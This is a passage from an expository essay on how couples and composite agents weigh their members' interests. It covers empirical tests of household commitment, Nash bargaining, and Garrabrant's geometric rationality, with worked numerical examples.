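*Why Not Subagents?* notes that if subagents would gain from a contract, a third party could arrange it and keep part of the gain. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing such contracts and explaining them to the customers. Ana and Ben already know which contract they want, so they would pay only for the power to enforce it.

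## When shifting weights show in outward behaviour: tests on households

The trader in the festival example knew how Ana and Ben's weights moved. Someone who sees only the couple's total purchases and savings may not be able to tell that the weights have moved, or even that two people are making the choices. Economists know when the weights affect these totals and have looked for the effects in data on real couples.

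### Couples that look like one person

Suppose each extra 1 of spending money adds 1 to the utility of whoever gets it, however much that person already has. Ana and Ben are choosing between two flats. The one near Ben's work is worth 5 more to him, and the one near Ana's work is worth 4 more to her. If they never pass up a change that benefits both, they take the flat near Ben's work, because in the other one Ben could pay Ana 4.5 to move and both would gain. Their relative power determines only how they divide the spending money. A promotion might give Ana more power and so a larger share, but that power alone would never make the couple change flats.

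This is the case of transferable utility. Chiappori and Mazzocco's general requirement is that, once the shared goods are fixed, each partner's utility rises linearly with their own spending, at the same rate for both. A couple with such preferences that wastes nothing behaves like a single consumer.

Transferable utility can even help a family that can't commit. Chiappori and Mazzocco discuss Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem" of 1974, in which a parent hands out money after the children have chosen how to behave and can't credibly threaten to withhold it. Becker argued that selfish children will still do whatever brings in the most for the family. Theodore Bergstrom proved in 1989 that this requires transferable utility. Suppose one of two children can earn 10 for the family by working an evening, which he dislikes as much as losing 6. If the parent compensates him for his effort and shares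 the remaining 4 between the children, he works. But if extra money does a child the same good whether or not he has worked, the parent may split the 10 evenly. The child would then get only 5 for work he dislikes as much as losing 6, so he stays at home.

Under a weaker condition, an observer can't infer the weights from the couple's shopping alone. If both partners divide each extra unit of money among goods in the same way, moving money from one to the other doesn't change the total bought of each good. Ben may need more food than Ana to begin with, as long as each spends, say, half of any extra money on food. Economists call this Gorman aggregation, after W. M. Gorman, who studied it in 1953.

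Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, applied Gorman's idea to risk. When a couple shares risks efficiently, its risk tolerance (roughly, how big a gamble it will accept for a given reward) is the sum of the partners' tolerances. With logarithmic utility, a person's tolerance equals their consumption. Ana and Ben's tolerances then add up to 2 however they divide their income of 2, and the couple responds to small gambles on that income like one person with logarithmic utility. Mazzocco's condition for this kind of aggregation is that each partner's tolerance rises linearly with their own consumption, at the same rate for both. If Ben were three times as risk-averse as Ana, his tolerance would be a third of his consumption. The couple's tolerance would be 1.33 with an even split and 1.43 if Ana received 1.151 and Ben 0.849, so the couple would accept larger gambles when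 Ana had more weight.

Under Mazzocco's condition, a couple with fixed weights looks like one agent. Shifting weights can affect saving even for a couple with logarithmic utility, though an outsider might not recognize the effect. Suppose Ana and Ben could save a little together and would lose the savings if they broke up. Next year there is a one-in-three chance that the partner who was not the last to be rich becomes rich and needs a larger share to stay. If that happens, the sum of their weights grows by 35.5%, so money in hand is worth that much more to the couple. Averaged over all three outcomes, the couple values money next year at 0.72 × (1 + 0.355/3), or about 0.81, of money now. To an outsider, they would look like one person somewhat more patient than either Ana or Ben.

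### What shopping reveals when tastes differ

Now suppose that Ana spends 80% of her share on food and Ben spends 20% of his, and that the rest goes on books. At constant prices, each partner's utility is still the logarithm of what they spend, plus a constant, so their weights move exactly as before. If w is Ana's weight when the two weights add up to 1, then

food's share of the couple's spending = 0.8 × w + 0.2 × (1 − w).

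This is 50% at equal weights and 54.5% when Ana's weight rises to 0.575. The last column below shows a couple whose partners each spend half their share on food.

| Year | Incomes | Ana's weight | Food's share, if they spend 80% and 20% on it | Food's share, if both spend 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Ana is rich | 0.575 | 54.5% | 50% |
| 2 | Equal | 0.575 | 54.5% | 50% |
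| 3 | Ben is rich | 0.425 | 45.5% | 50% |
| 4 | Equal | 0.425 | 45.5% | 50% |

Each couple has the same total income and faces the same prices every year. A single consumer with fixed tastes and one favourite basket for each budget would buy the same things in all five years, as the couple in the last column does. The other couple's purchases change whenever a different partner becomes the most recent one to have been rich.

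A defender of the single-consumer view could still say that the couple began to like food less in year 3. Economists therefore look for patterns that changes in taste are unlikely to produce.

### Tests on what couples buy

If a couple behaves like a single consumer, its purchases should depend on the partners' total income and not on who received it, at least for income that doesn't come from working. This property is called income pooling, and Chiappori and Mazzocco report that tests generally reject it.

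But passing the test would not have shown that a couple acts as one agent. Suppose Ana and Ben don't cooperate, and each decides how much to pay into a joint heating fund. If 10 of Ana's income became Ben's, he would pay in 10 more and she would pay in 10 less, leaving the heating and their private spending unchanged. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian derived this result in 1986 for spouses who both contribute to the same shared good. Such a couple pools its income and so passes the test, but it spends that income inefficiently because each partner ignores the other's benefit from the heating.

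Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, used a more informative test, based on prices. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a cent, a consumer gets just enough extra money to be no worse off, and her purchases of tea change by some amount. If the price of tea had risen by a cent instead, with the same kind of compensation, her purchases of coffee would have changed by the same amount. Economists arrange these responses in a table called the Slutsky matrix, with a row for each good and a column for each price. The table is symmetric for a single consumer.

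For a couple, a price change can also alter the weights, for instance by making life alone more expensive for Ben than for Ana, and then the symmetry can fail. Browning and Chiappori showed that this failure is limited, because two partners have only one relative weight between them. Suppose that each rise of 0.01 in Ana's weight leads the couple to spend 4 more on food, 3 less on travel and 1 less on clothes. A price change that raises her weight by 0.02 then adds 8 to food and takes 6 from travel and 2 from clothes, on top of what the couple would do with fixed weights. Whichever price changes, the extra effect is a multiple of the same three amounts. These effects form a matrix of rank one, so a couple's Slutsky matrix must be a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one. For a group of k members, the added matrix can have rank up to k − 1.

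Browning and Chiappori tested this on Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and did not reject the weaker rank-one condition for couples. The result for single people helps to rule out a fault in the general method, which would probably have produced violations for them too. The rank-one result is weaker evidence on its own, because the condition is easier to satisfy than symmetry and excludes nothing when there are fewer than five goods. But it does count against the rival explanation that spouses don't cooperate. Non-cooperation would also violate symmetry, but Chiappori and Mazzocco note that the extra matrix would then have a rank higher than one.

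The assumption that families waste nothing does not hold everywhere. Christopher Udry found in 1994 that rural households in Burkina Faso farmed plots controlled by women less intensively than plots controlled by men. Such a household could grow more by moving some labour and fertilizer to the women's plots, so no set of Pareto weights, fixed or shifting, describes its choices.

These tests also can't show whether a couple's weights change during the marriage. Two couples with the same total income might buy different things because they settled on different weights when they married and kept them for life.

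### Tests on whether weights change during marriage

Mazzocco's 2007 paper tests whether partners in a household can commit to fixed weights. It uses Euler equations, which link a household's spending in one period to the spending it expects in the next. Later changes in bargaining power enter the equation only if the partners couldn't commit to their initial weights. Mazzocco showed that setting certain terms in the equation without commitment to zero gives the equation with commitment. He estimated those terms with the US Consumer Expenditure Survey and strongly rejected commitment.

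Lise and Yamada (2014), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, measured the weights more directly, from how much each spouse spent on themselves and how they used their time. They used data from 1993 to 2007 from a Japanese panel survey whose first group had 1,500 participants (slides, *Sharing and Commitment*). The more a wife earned relative to her husband when they married, the more weight she had. An unexpected change in relative wages during the marriage had about half as strong an effect, which was statistically significant only when the change was large.

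Lise and Yamada conclude that couples insure each other fully against small shocks and renegotiate after large ones. The interval rule for Ana and Ben predicts this, since the ratio of their weights stays constant until one of them would rather leave. But even if every shock moved the weights in proportion to its size, the estimates might be significant only for large shocks, because the effects of small ones are harder to detect.

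The weights also move if spouses have no commitment at all and bargain afresh each year. In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) point out that Mazzocco's test and Lise and Yamada's can't distinguish this from limited commitment. Theloudis and colleagues distinguish the two by looking at past news as well as current news.

| | Does this year's wage news affect the weights? | Does wage news from earlier years still affect them? |
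|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | No | No |
| Limited commitment | Yes, if it would make someone leave | Yes, until another threat to leave overrides it |
| Fresh bargaining every year | Yes | No |

For example, if Ana and Ben bargained afresh every year, they would divide their income the same way in years 2 and 4, but under limited commitment they don't.

Theloudis and colleagues applied the test to about two decades of data on married couples from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey. They examined how each spouse's working hours changed after unexpected changes in either spouse's wage. A rise in Ana's wage makes the couple richer, which by itself would lead Ben to work less. But if it also gives Ana more weight, she takes more leisure and Ben works more. After allowing for ordinary responses to wages and wealth, Theloudis and colleagues found these opposite effects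 for both past and current wage changes. They rejected both full commitment and fresh bargaining.

The two opposite effects together are better evidence than either alone. If Ben fell ill, his wage might drop and Ana might cut her hours to look after him, which could look like a rise in her weight. But illness would usually make Ben work less too, whereas a loss of weight should make him work more.

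The couples also differed widely, and many showed no sign that wage news changed their weights. Theloudis and colleagues classify these couples as fully committed, but they may be no more able to bind themselves than the others. If their discount factor is above about 0.81, Ana and Ben can keep an even split permanently without a court to enforce it, and a researcher would see constant weights. Weights can also stay constant because neither spouse has yet had an offer good enough to make leaving attractive.

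The data also don't show why a spouse with no binding constraint keeps to the earlier terms. Ana and Ben keep to theirs because either would lose all future sharing by refusing. Theloudis and colleagues model a life with a last year, when no future sharing is left to lose, so the threat fails in that year and, by backward induction, in every earlier one. They therefore have to assume that spouses follow the plan for as long as staying is better than leaving, which they acknowledge is a lot of commitment.

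### Other reasons for the same patterns

The weights of a fully committed couple can also shift if the partners differ in patience or disagree about probabilities. *Consume now or later?* examines whether unequal patience can explain why some households, judging by their spending, seem to change their minds over time. Limited differences in patience between partners could account for the choices of 98.4% of the households. But the panel was short, and it is easier to find preferences that fit when there are few observations of each household. Unequal patience also can't explain the American results, because it shifts the weights steadily over time, whatever happens to wages.

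Disagreement about probabilities is harder to rule out. Suppose each spouse is too optimistic about their own career, and a court will enforce whatever they sign. Their best contract then gives lasting extra weight to whoever does well, as in the earlier promotion example. Good news about Ana's wage would raise her leisure and Ben's hours for years, as in the American data, even though neither could ever leave. The Japanese results fit this explanation less well if small surprises really have no effect, because under such a contract even a small surprise should move the weights a little.

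Affection also complicates the measurements. Suppose Ben's utility is the sum of what he gets from his own consumption and 0.2 times what Ana gets from hers, while Ana cares only about her own. With equal weights on their full utilities, the couple acts as if it gave Ana's consumption a weight of 1.2 and Ben's a weight of 1. Chiappori and Mazzocco show that any efficient choice by partners who care about each other's welfare in this way could also have come from selfish partners with suitable weights. If Ana's measured weight rose to 1.3, an economist could not tell from that figure alone whether she had gained power or Ben had grown fonder of her.

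### From couples to other composites

The household studies show that the weights in real groups can shift in response to events and still reflect those events later. The studies don't establish whether such a group has a fixed goal under constraints or a changing goal, since both descriptions fit the same behaviour.

The household tests are also a weak guide to how often the weights move in other kinds of composite. Spouses can divorce and marry someone else, and the law decides what each keeps. If the drives within one person lose more by ceasing to cooperate than a spouse loses by divorcing, their constraints will bind less often and their weights will move less.

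The methods are also hard to apply to drives within a person. Economists can observe each spouse's wage and hours of work, and can study single people to learn how individuals behave on their own. Drives have no separate wages and cannot be observed in isolation. *Individual Rather Than Household Euler Equations* (Mazzocco 2006) offers partial help by showing that economists can recover each household member's preferences without observing what each member consumes. Doing the same for drives would still require knowing how many there are and finding events that affect one of them more than the others.

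Without such information, we can't easily tell a person with competing drives from a person with habits. If someone eats out more after a good year at work and keeps doing so in later, ordinary years, one of her drives may have gained weight, or she may have got used to restaurants.

A change in the terms of leaving would help distinguish shifting weights from habits. Chiappori and Mazzocco mention a House of Lords decision in 2000 that moved English divorce settlements towards an equal division of assets, and ask whether it affected couples who were unlikely to divorce. If threats to leave set the weights, the decision should have affected these couples even though they stayed together. A law that made leaving impossible from the start would keep food at 50% of Ana and Ben's spending every year. If habits formed in rich years had caused the swings between 45.5% and 54.5%, we would not expect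 the law to stop them.

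## Nash bargaining and weights that depend on the alternatives

The rule for threats to leave determines how Ana's and Ben's weights change, but not where they start. So far we have started them at 1 to 1. Harsanyi's theorem can't justify that choice, because any positive weights satisfy its premises. The mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining picks a starting point using only what the parties could achieve together and what each would get if they failed to agree.

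### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) considers two expected-utility maximizers who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. A bargaining problem consists of the utility pairs they could reach together and a disagreement point, the pair they receive if they don't agree. The set of reachable pairs is convex because the parties can use a lottery to choose between outcomes.

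Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about disagreement alone. In this respect the disagreement point is like an outside option. But Nash's bargainers can walk away only before they agree, because the theory assumes they keep any agreement they make.

Nash requires a rule for choosing a pair to satisfy four axioms, given here in the modern form that Kıbrıs uses:

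- Pareto optimality: no available agreement is better for one party and no worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility scale doesn't change the actual agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some alternatives disappear but the chosen agreement and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

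Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, it selects the one that maximizes

(Ana's utility − her disagreement utility) × (Ben's utility − his disagreement utility).

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap possessions but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

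Contraction independence is the most disputed axiom. Nash defends it by arguing that two people who would settle on a bargain should be willing to rule out some of the other bargains in advance. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 and proposed a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have gained. Another defence of Nash's rule doesn't rely on the axioms. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something, and the result approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient.

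### The weights behind the product

The point that maximizes the product also maximizes a weighted sum. Let g be Ana's gain over disagreement at that point, and k be Ben's. If a small change adds x to Ana's utility and y to Ben's, the product changes by about k × x + g × y. Dividing by g × k, which is positive, gives

x/g + y/k.

Suppose some available pair made this positive. The couple could then toss a heavily biased coin that gave them a small chance of that pair and otherwise left them where they were. This would raise the product, so they couldn't have been at its maximum. No available pair therefore has a higher value of

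(1/g) × Ana's utility + (1/k) × Ben's utility.

Each partner's implied weight is inversely proportional to their gain. Bill's weight is 1/12 and Jack's is 1/5, a ratio of 5 to 12. But their solution is at a corner of the frontier, so any weight for Bill between a third and a half of Jack's would select the same swap.

Nash's proof relies on the same line. He rescales the utilities so that the point with the highest product becomes (1, 1) and shows that no available pair of utilities then sums to more than 2. The set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side on that line. By Pareto optimality and symmetry, the solution for the square is (1, 1), and by contraction independence, it is also the solution for the original set.

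### One frontier, two disagreement points

Suppose again that Ana and Ben divide 100 a week and have square-root utilities, now scaled so that the full 100 gives a utility of 1. Their frontier is the quarter circle u₁² + u₂² = 1, where u₁ is Ana's utility and u₂ is Ben's.

If neither would have anything alone, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The problem is symmetric, so each gets 50, which gives a utility of about 0.707, and their weights are equal.

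Now suppose Ana would have 25 a week alone and Ben would still have nothing, which moves the disagreement point to (0.5, 0). They maximize (u₁ − 0.5) × u₂ on the circle. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2u₁² − 0.5u₁ − 1 = 0, so u₁ is about 0.843 and u₂ about 0.538. Ana gets about 71 of the 100. Their gains over the disagreement point are 0.343 and 0.538. The weights are the inverses of these gains, scaled to add up to 1, which gives about 0.61 for Ana and 0.39 for Ben.

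The couple's tastes and joint options are the same in both cases, so a composite with fixed weights would choose the same point both times. Kıbrıs observes that the rule of maximizing the sum of utilities ignores the disagreement point. The first choice fits equal weights and the second fits weights of 0.61 and 0.39, but no single pair of weights fits both.

While the disagreement point stays fixed, Nash's rule corresponds to one ranking, since it always picks the pair with the highest product. But this ranking violates independence. With disagreement at (0, 0), giving everything to Ana and giving everything to Ben both have a product of 0. A fair coin toss between them gives each an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so Nash's rule ranks the toss above both results. Independence would make it no better than either. Nash's rule still satisfies unanimity because it multiplies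 expected utilities, unlike the couple in the earlier example, who violated Pareto indifference by multiplying utilities outcome by outcome.

In *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, the parties first use their bargaining power to settle on a set of weights the composite may use, and an arbitrator then picks weights and an outcome for each bargain by a maximin rule. For example, suppose the set contains every pair of positive weights whose product is 1. If Ana gains x and Ben gains y, the lowest weighted total across these pairs is 2√(xy). The arbitrator picks the outcome that maximizes this minimum, which is the Nash solution.

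### Where equal gains and the highest total coincide

Each partner's implied weight is one divided by that partner's gain, so the weight times the gain is 1 for both. On the circle, if we measure Ana's utility in units of 0.343 and Ben's in units of 0.538, both gain 1, and no agreement gives a total above 2. In these units, someone who wants equal gains and someone who wants the highest total would recommend the same division.

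Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, accepts an outcome only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, credits Shapley with showing that only the Nash solution meets this condition without depending on the original scales. This agreement between equity and efficiency doesn't settle disputes about fairness between people whose utilities we can already compare, because the units come from the solution itself. Ana's unit is small because her gain is small.

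If we keep the original scales, the two aims usually conflict, and for two people the Nash solution lies between them. *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* adds that it also lies between normalized versions of the two, where we measure each person's gain as a fraction of the most they could gain. Here are the choices on the circle with disagreement at (0.5, 0):

| Rule | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Ana's share of the 100 |
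|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.707 | 0.707 | 50 |
| Nash | 0.843 | 0.538 | 71 |
| Equal gains | 0.911 | 0.411 | 83 |
| Highest total of normalized gains | 0.866 | 0.500 | 75 |
| Equal normalized gains (Kalai and Smorodinsky) | 0.826 | 0.564 | 68 |

Economists disagree about whether the Nash solution favours the utilitarian or the egalitarian aim. Horace Brock called it egalitarian in 1979 because it gives each party the same ratio of marginal utility to utility. Rachmilevitch concluded the opposite in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (2015). In the 2023 paper, Rachmilevitch uses Brock's ratio to determine which aim the solution favours in each case where two people divide a pie of size 1. The midpoint between the two aims is the division at which utility minus marginal utility is the same for both people. The Nash solution lies on the utilitarian side of this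 midpoint if Brock's ratio at the solution is below 1, and on the egalitarian side if it is above 1.

Suppose Ana gets a share x of the pie, with utility x^0.3, and Ben gets the rest, with utility (1 − x)^0.5. Maximizing total utility gives Ana about 35.3% of the pie, the Nash solution gives her 37.5%, and equalizing utilities gives her 41.2%. The midpoint is about 37.8%. The ratio is 0.8, so this case counts as utilitarian. But the midpoint depends on the unit for measuring pie, because it subtracts a marginal utility from a utility. If we count in units of two pies, all the marginal utilities double, the ratio becomes 1.6, and the same division counts as egalitarian. The Nash solution lies between the two aims whichever unit we choose, so that result is more useful.

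But it fails for three people. Suppose a cake is worth 4 to Ana, 3 to Ben and 1 to Carl, and each one's utility is proportional to their share. Maximizing the total gives Ana everything, equalizing gains gives each person a utility of about 0.63, and the Nash solution gives each a third of the cake. Ben then gets a utility of 1, more than under either of the other rules. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* finds a similar failure. It requires that whenever a larger set of options lowers either the total utility or the lowest utility, the other rises. For two people, only the Nash solution satisfies this along with other standard axioms, but for three or more, no rule does. The Nash solution is therefore harder to defend as a compromise between the two aims for a person made up of many drives.

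### Settling before or after the news

Implied weights also change with the set of alternatives when the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Suppose a tax halves the utility that Ben gets from any amount of money. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so the couple still splits the 100 evenly. Ana gains 0.707 and Ben 0.354, so his implied weight is now twice hers. With equal weights, the couple would have given Ana 80 and Ben 20.

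Now suppose a fair coin decides which of them pays the tax. If they bargain after the toss, they split the money evenly either way, and each expects a utility of 0.530. But before the toss, both would prefer a plan that gives 80 to whoever escapes the tax, because each would then expect 0.559. Nash bargaining before the toss selects that plan. Bargaining after the toss is wasteful in the same way as the couple's earlier plan for having 100 or 200 a week.

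Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that a Pareto-optimal rule satisfying a linearity condition must maximize a weighted sum of utilities, with the same weights for every problem. The condition amounts to requiring that it make no difference whether people settle before or after they learn which problem they face. So if a composite's weights depend on its alternatives, its choices can depend on when its subagents bargain.

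Myerson's second theorem weakens linearity to a concavity condition, under which nobody expects to do worse by agreeing before the uncertainty is resolved. With Pareto optimality and contraction independence, this leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Nash's rule is neither, so under it someone must sometimes prefer to wait. For example, suppose Ana and Ben will get a cake they can share if a coin lands heads, and one that only Ana can eat if it lands tails. Each values a whole edible cake at 1 and part of one in proportion. If they bargain after the toss, Ana expects ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75 and Ben expects 0.25. If they bargain before it, Ben gets the whole cake after heads, because Ana will have hers after tails. Each then expects 0.5, so Ana prefers to wait.

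### Bargaining once, every year, or under constraints

We can now compare three ways for Ana and Ben to share their uneven incomes, with a discount factor of 0.72.

In the first, they bargain once and a court enforces the result. If they bargain in year 0, when their incomes are equal, their positions are symmetric and they agree to consume 1 each for life. If they first bargain in a year when Ana is rich, her outside option is worth 0.159 and Ben's is worth −0.940. The Nash solution gives her 1.139 and him 0.861 every year, and her weight is about 1.32 times his. In both cases the weights stay fixed and the couple keeps its plan.

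In the second case, the partners have no court to enforce an agreement, and they bargain afresh whenever their outside options change. They know they will reopen the terms, so each bargain settles only the current split. Suppose that if they fail to agree, they live apart for good. In equal-income years, they consume 1 each. In other years, how much the rich partner gives depends on how much sharing they expect later.

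Suppose both expect whoever is rich to give 0.01 in every later year. That prospect is worth about 0.0114 to each of them now. Under Nash's rule, the rich partner then gives about half of that value, 0.0057. But if they expect gifts of 0.0057, the gift falls to 0.0033, and so on. Larger gifts shrink in the same way, so the only gift they can consistently expect is zero. Ana and Ben end up no better off than if they lived alone.

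The third composite uses the constrained-efficient contract from earlier, whose weights change only when a partner would otherwise leave. The table gives each partner's average yearly utility when all three composites start in an equal-income year.

| How the couple decides | When its weights move | Rich partner consumes (0.72 / 0.85) | Average utility (0.72 / 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bargain, with a court | Never | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
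| A new bargain when outside options change | Whenever incomes change | 1.5 / 1.44 | −0.096 / −0.073 |
| Constrained-efficient contract | When a constraint binds | 1.151 / 1 | −0.012 / 0 |

The first composite shares risk best, but it needs the court to do so. The third shares risk nearly as well and keeps to its plan without a court. The second can't keep to either of these plans, even if both partners would have voted for that plan in year 0.

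The second composite does badly even when the partners are patient. With a discount factor of 0.85, neither partner would leave an even split, but if Ana and Ben bargain again each year, whoever is rich keeps 1.44 of an income of 1.5. A better outside option raises a partner's weight even if that partner would have stayed on the old terms, whereas under the constrained-efficient contract it changes nothing in that case.

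The partners in the third composite still need a rule such as Nash bargaining, because they have to choose one of the many plans they could sustain. The set of sustainable plans is convex, and living alone can serve as the disagreement point. In year 0, Nash bargaining selects equal starting weights, and each partner gains 0.221 over living alone.

If Ana is rich when they first bargain, any weight ratio between 1.355 and 3 keeps both of them in the arrangement. The Nash solution is a ratio of about 1.99, with gains of 0.193 for Ana and 0.383 for Ben. Ana consumes 1.33 until their incomes change. If their incomes then become equal, the ratio falls to 1.362, the highest Ben will accept. In Ben's first rich year, the ratio falls to the usual 0.738, and the first bargain no longer has any effect.

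This weakens one of the earlier arguments that the couple has a fixed goal at the start, which relied on the same starting weights predicting the couple's choices with and without a court. If Ana and Ben use Nash bargaining in a year when Ana is rich, their starting ratio is 1.32 with a court and 1.99 without one. Each plan maximizes a fixed weighted sum over its own menu, but the weights partly depend on the menu. In year 0 the two ratios agree only because the partners' positions are symmetric.

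## Geometric rationality and fairness across possible worlds

Nash's rule can rank a coin toss between two outcomes above either outcome, which independence forbids. One response is to treat the rule as a way for separate people to reach a deal rather than as anyone's preferences. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued in a 2022 series of posts that we should drop independence instead. He thinks a rational agent may weigh its own parts much as Nash's bargainers weigh each other, and he calls this geometric rationality.

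### A geometric average of expected utilities

Garrabrant's agent contains several utility functions, each running from 0 to 1 and each with a share of the influence. The shares add up to 1. To score a lottery, we calculate its expected utility for each subagent, raise each result to the power of that subagent's share, and multiply. For Alice and Bob with equal shares,

score = √(Alice's expected utility × Bob's expected utility).

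An agent is geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by a score of this kind. Expected-utility maximizers are geometrically rational too, since one utility function can have the whole share.

A reader asked why the definition uses a geometric average over subagents but an ordinary one over outcomes. Kelly betting, a rule for gamblers, uses a geometric average over outcomes. Garrabrant replied that his definition is mainly about Nash bargaining, and that a Kelly bettor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

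In his main example, Alice and Bob are married and choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. California would be much better than either for Bob and about as good as Boston for Alice. Garrabrant describes these preferences in words, and the following numbers fit them:

| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
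| Boston | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| California | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

We can compare products directly, because taking the square root doesn't change their order. If California is not an option, Boston beats Atlanta. But a fair coin toss between the two cities gives Alice an expected 0.4 and Bob 0.3, for a product of 0.12, so the couple prefers the toss to either city. This is because we average over the coin toss before multiplying, and a product is larger when its factors are more nearly equal.

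This violates independence. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, so they should still prefer Boston when each option is mixed evenly with Boston. Mixing Boston with Boston just gives Boston, yet the couple prefers the even mixture of Atlanta and Boston.

### An 80% chance of California

Bob has applied for a job in California, and the couple puts his chance of getting an offer next week at 80%. They will move there if he gets it, and they have to decide where to go if he doesn't.

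| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.230 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |

Atlanta is now the better fallback. It raises Alice's expected utility by 40% and lowers Bob's by only about 9%, because most of his expected utility comes from California. With these utilities, the couple switches from Boston to Atlanta once the chance of an offer exceeds one in nine.

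Garrabrant thinks they will clearly accept the job. The formula gives the same answer if they can't toss coins. If they can, their best plan is to turn down the California offer about 13% of the time and go to Atlanta instead. Alice's expected gain is then 0.322 and Bob's is 0.725. Since implied weights are inversely proportional to expected gains, her weight is 2.25 times his. If there were no chance of California, their best coin toss would give each of them an expected gain of 0.35, so their weights would be equal.

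The result also depends on where each utility scale has its zero. Multiplying Alice's utilities by a constant changes nothing, but adding 0.7 to each makes Boston the better fallback. In Nash bargaining, the disagreement point sets the zero. According to a December 2025 exposition of Garrabrant's series, he mostly relies on natural zeros, such as having no money, but these don't exist for everything people care about.

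### The trader's penny

After the couple chooses Atlanta over Boston as their fallback and Bob doesn't get the job, a trader might try to make money by offering to let them move to Boston for a penny. They prefer Boston when those are the only two cities available, so they should pay for a choice they could have made for free.

Garrabrant says they would turn the offer down. They agreed on Atlanta because Bob would be very well off in the worlds where he got the job, and they still take those worlds into account after learning that they aren't in one. Garrabrant calls this being updateless, meaning that the couple carries out the policy it judged best before the news came.

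The couple keeps dynamic consistency but gives up both separability and independence, as Hayashi's inequality-averse groups do under uncertainty. It is safe from the trader because its weights don't change when the news arrives. In the plan with coin tosses, weights of 2.25 to 1 fit the couple's choices both with and without an offer.

Garrabrant says the couple might still choose Atlanta even if they never discussed a fallback before the employer withdrew the offer. His reason is that they would have agreed to Atlanta if they had thought about it in time.

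This raises the question of how far back they should look. Suppose that a year ago there was an even chance that Alice would get a job in Denver, worth 1 to her and 0.1 to Bob. If she didn't, Bob would apply in California, with the same odds as before. As of a year ago, falling back on Boston gives Alice an expected 0.60 and Bob 0.50, for a product of 0.300, while falling back on Atlanta gives them 0.64 and 0.46, for a product of 0.294. So the couple should go to Boston if last year's prospects count and to Atlanta if only last week's do.

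Gustafsson raises this problem for ex-ante prioritarianism, the rule that left everyone worse off when it was reapplied to their prospects after each event. Garrabrant's rule is a version of it, since ranking by a product is the same as ranking by a sum of logarithms. A resolute version avoids the loss by always calculating from one privileged point in the past, but Gustafsson finds every choice of that point arbitrary. If the point is each agent's first decision, two agents can have different points and together still make everyone worse off. If it is the beginning of time, people who might never have existed may have no well-defined expectations.

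For a couple, a better candidate is the date the partners made their agreement. That date exists only if they made an agreement, so this doesn't cover Garrabrant's hypothetical agreements.

Gustafsson also objects that people who follow a resolute rule can knowingly favour the better off, although the rule was supposed to favour the worse off. Once the couple knows there is no offer, Bob gets 0.1 in Atlanta, whereas the worse-off partner in Boston would get 0.2. One reader of Garrabrant's post suggested helping whichever partner has had worse luck, which would restore independence. For example, the couple could score each outcome by the logarithm of the product of their utilities and average the scores. Boston would then be the fallback whatever the chance of California. But a couple that multiplies utilities outcome by outcome violates Pareto indifference, as we saw with the holidays.

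### Whether Bob cares about the other worlds

Garrabrant's answer to the trader assumes that a good result for Bob in one world can make up for a bad one in another, but he argues in a different post that this isn't true for some preferences.

Garrabrant imagines a person who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. There are five kinds of world, in which an hour's work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good. If the two subagents bargain over all five, the person only works in the three worlds where work does the most good and only plays in the other two. Garrabrant thinks this exploits the part that likes games, because that part wants to play in the world it is in and gains nothing from games played elsewhere. Even before finding out which world it was in, it would have asked for equal playing time in each.

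He therefore splits the game-playing part into five, one for each world, each with a fifteenth of the influence. The person now spends none of their time working in the worst world, and a half, two-thirds, three-quarters and four-fifths in the others, so they still play for a fifth of the time where work does the most good.

If we split both Alice and Bob in the same way, California no longer affects the fallback. The Alice and Bob who got no offer bargain only over the two cities, and Boston wins by 0.10 to 0.06. So the case for Atlanta requires at least one of them to care about the whole range of possible worlds. This is natural while they are waiting for news of the job, but less so afterwards, when Bob is preparing to move to Atlanta.

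The result also depends on how many decisions the subagents bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat competing moral theories as bargainers and call this the problem of small worlds. Theories that bargain over one decision at a time miss compromises in which each gives way where it cares less. They can find these compromises if they bargain over every decision they might ever face, but nobody could carry out the calculation.

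### Putting the job offer into the outcome

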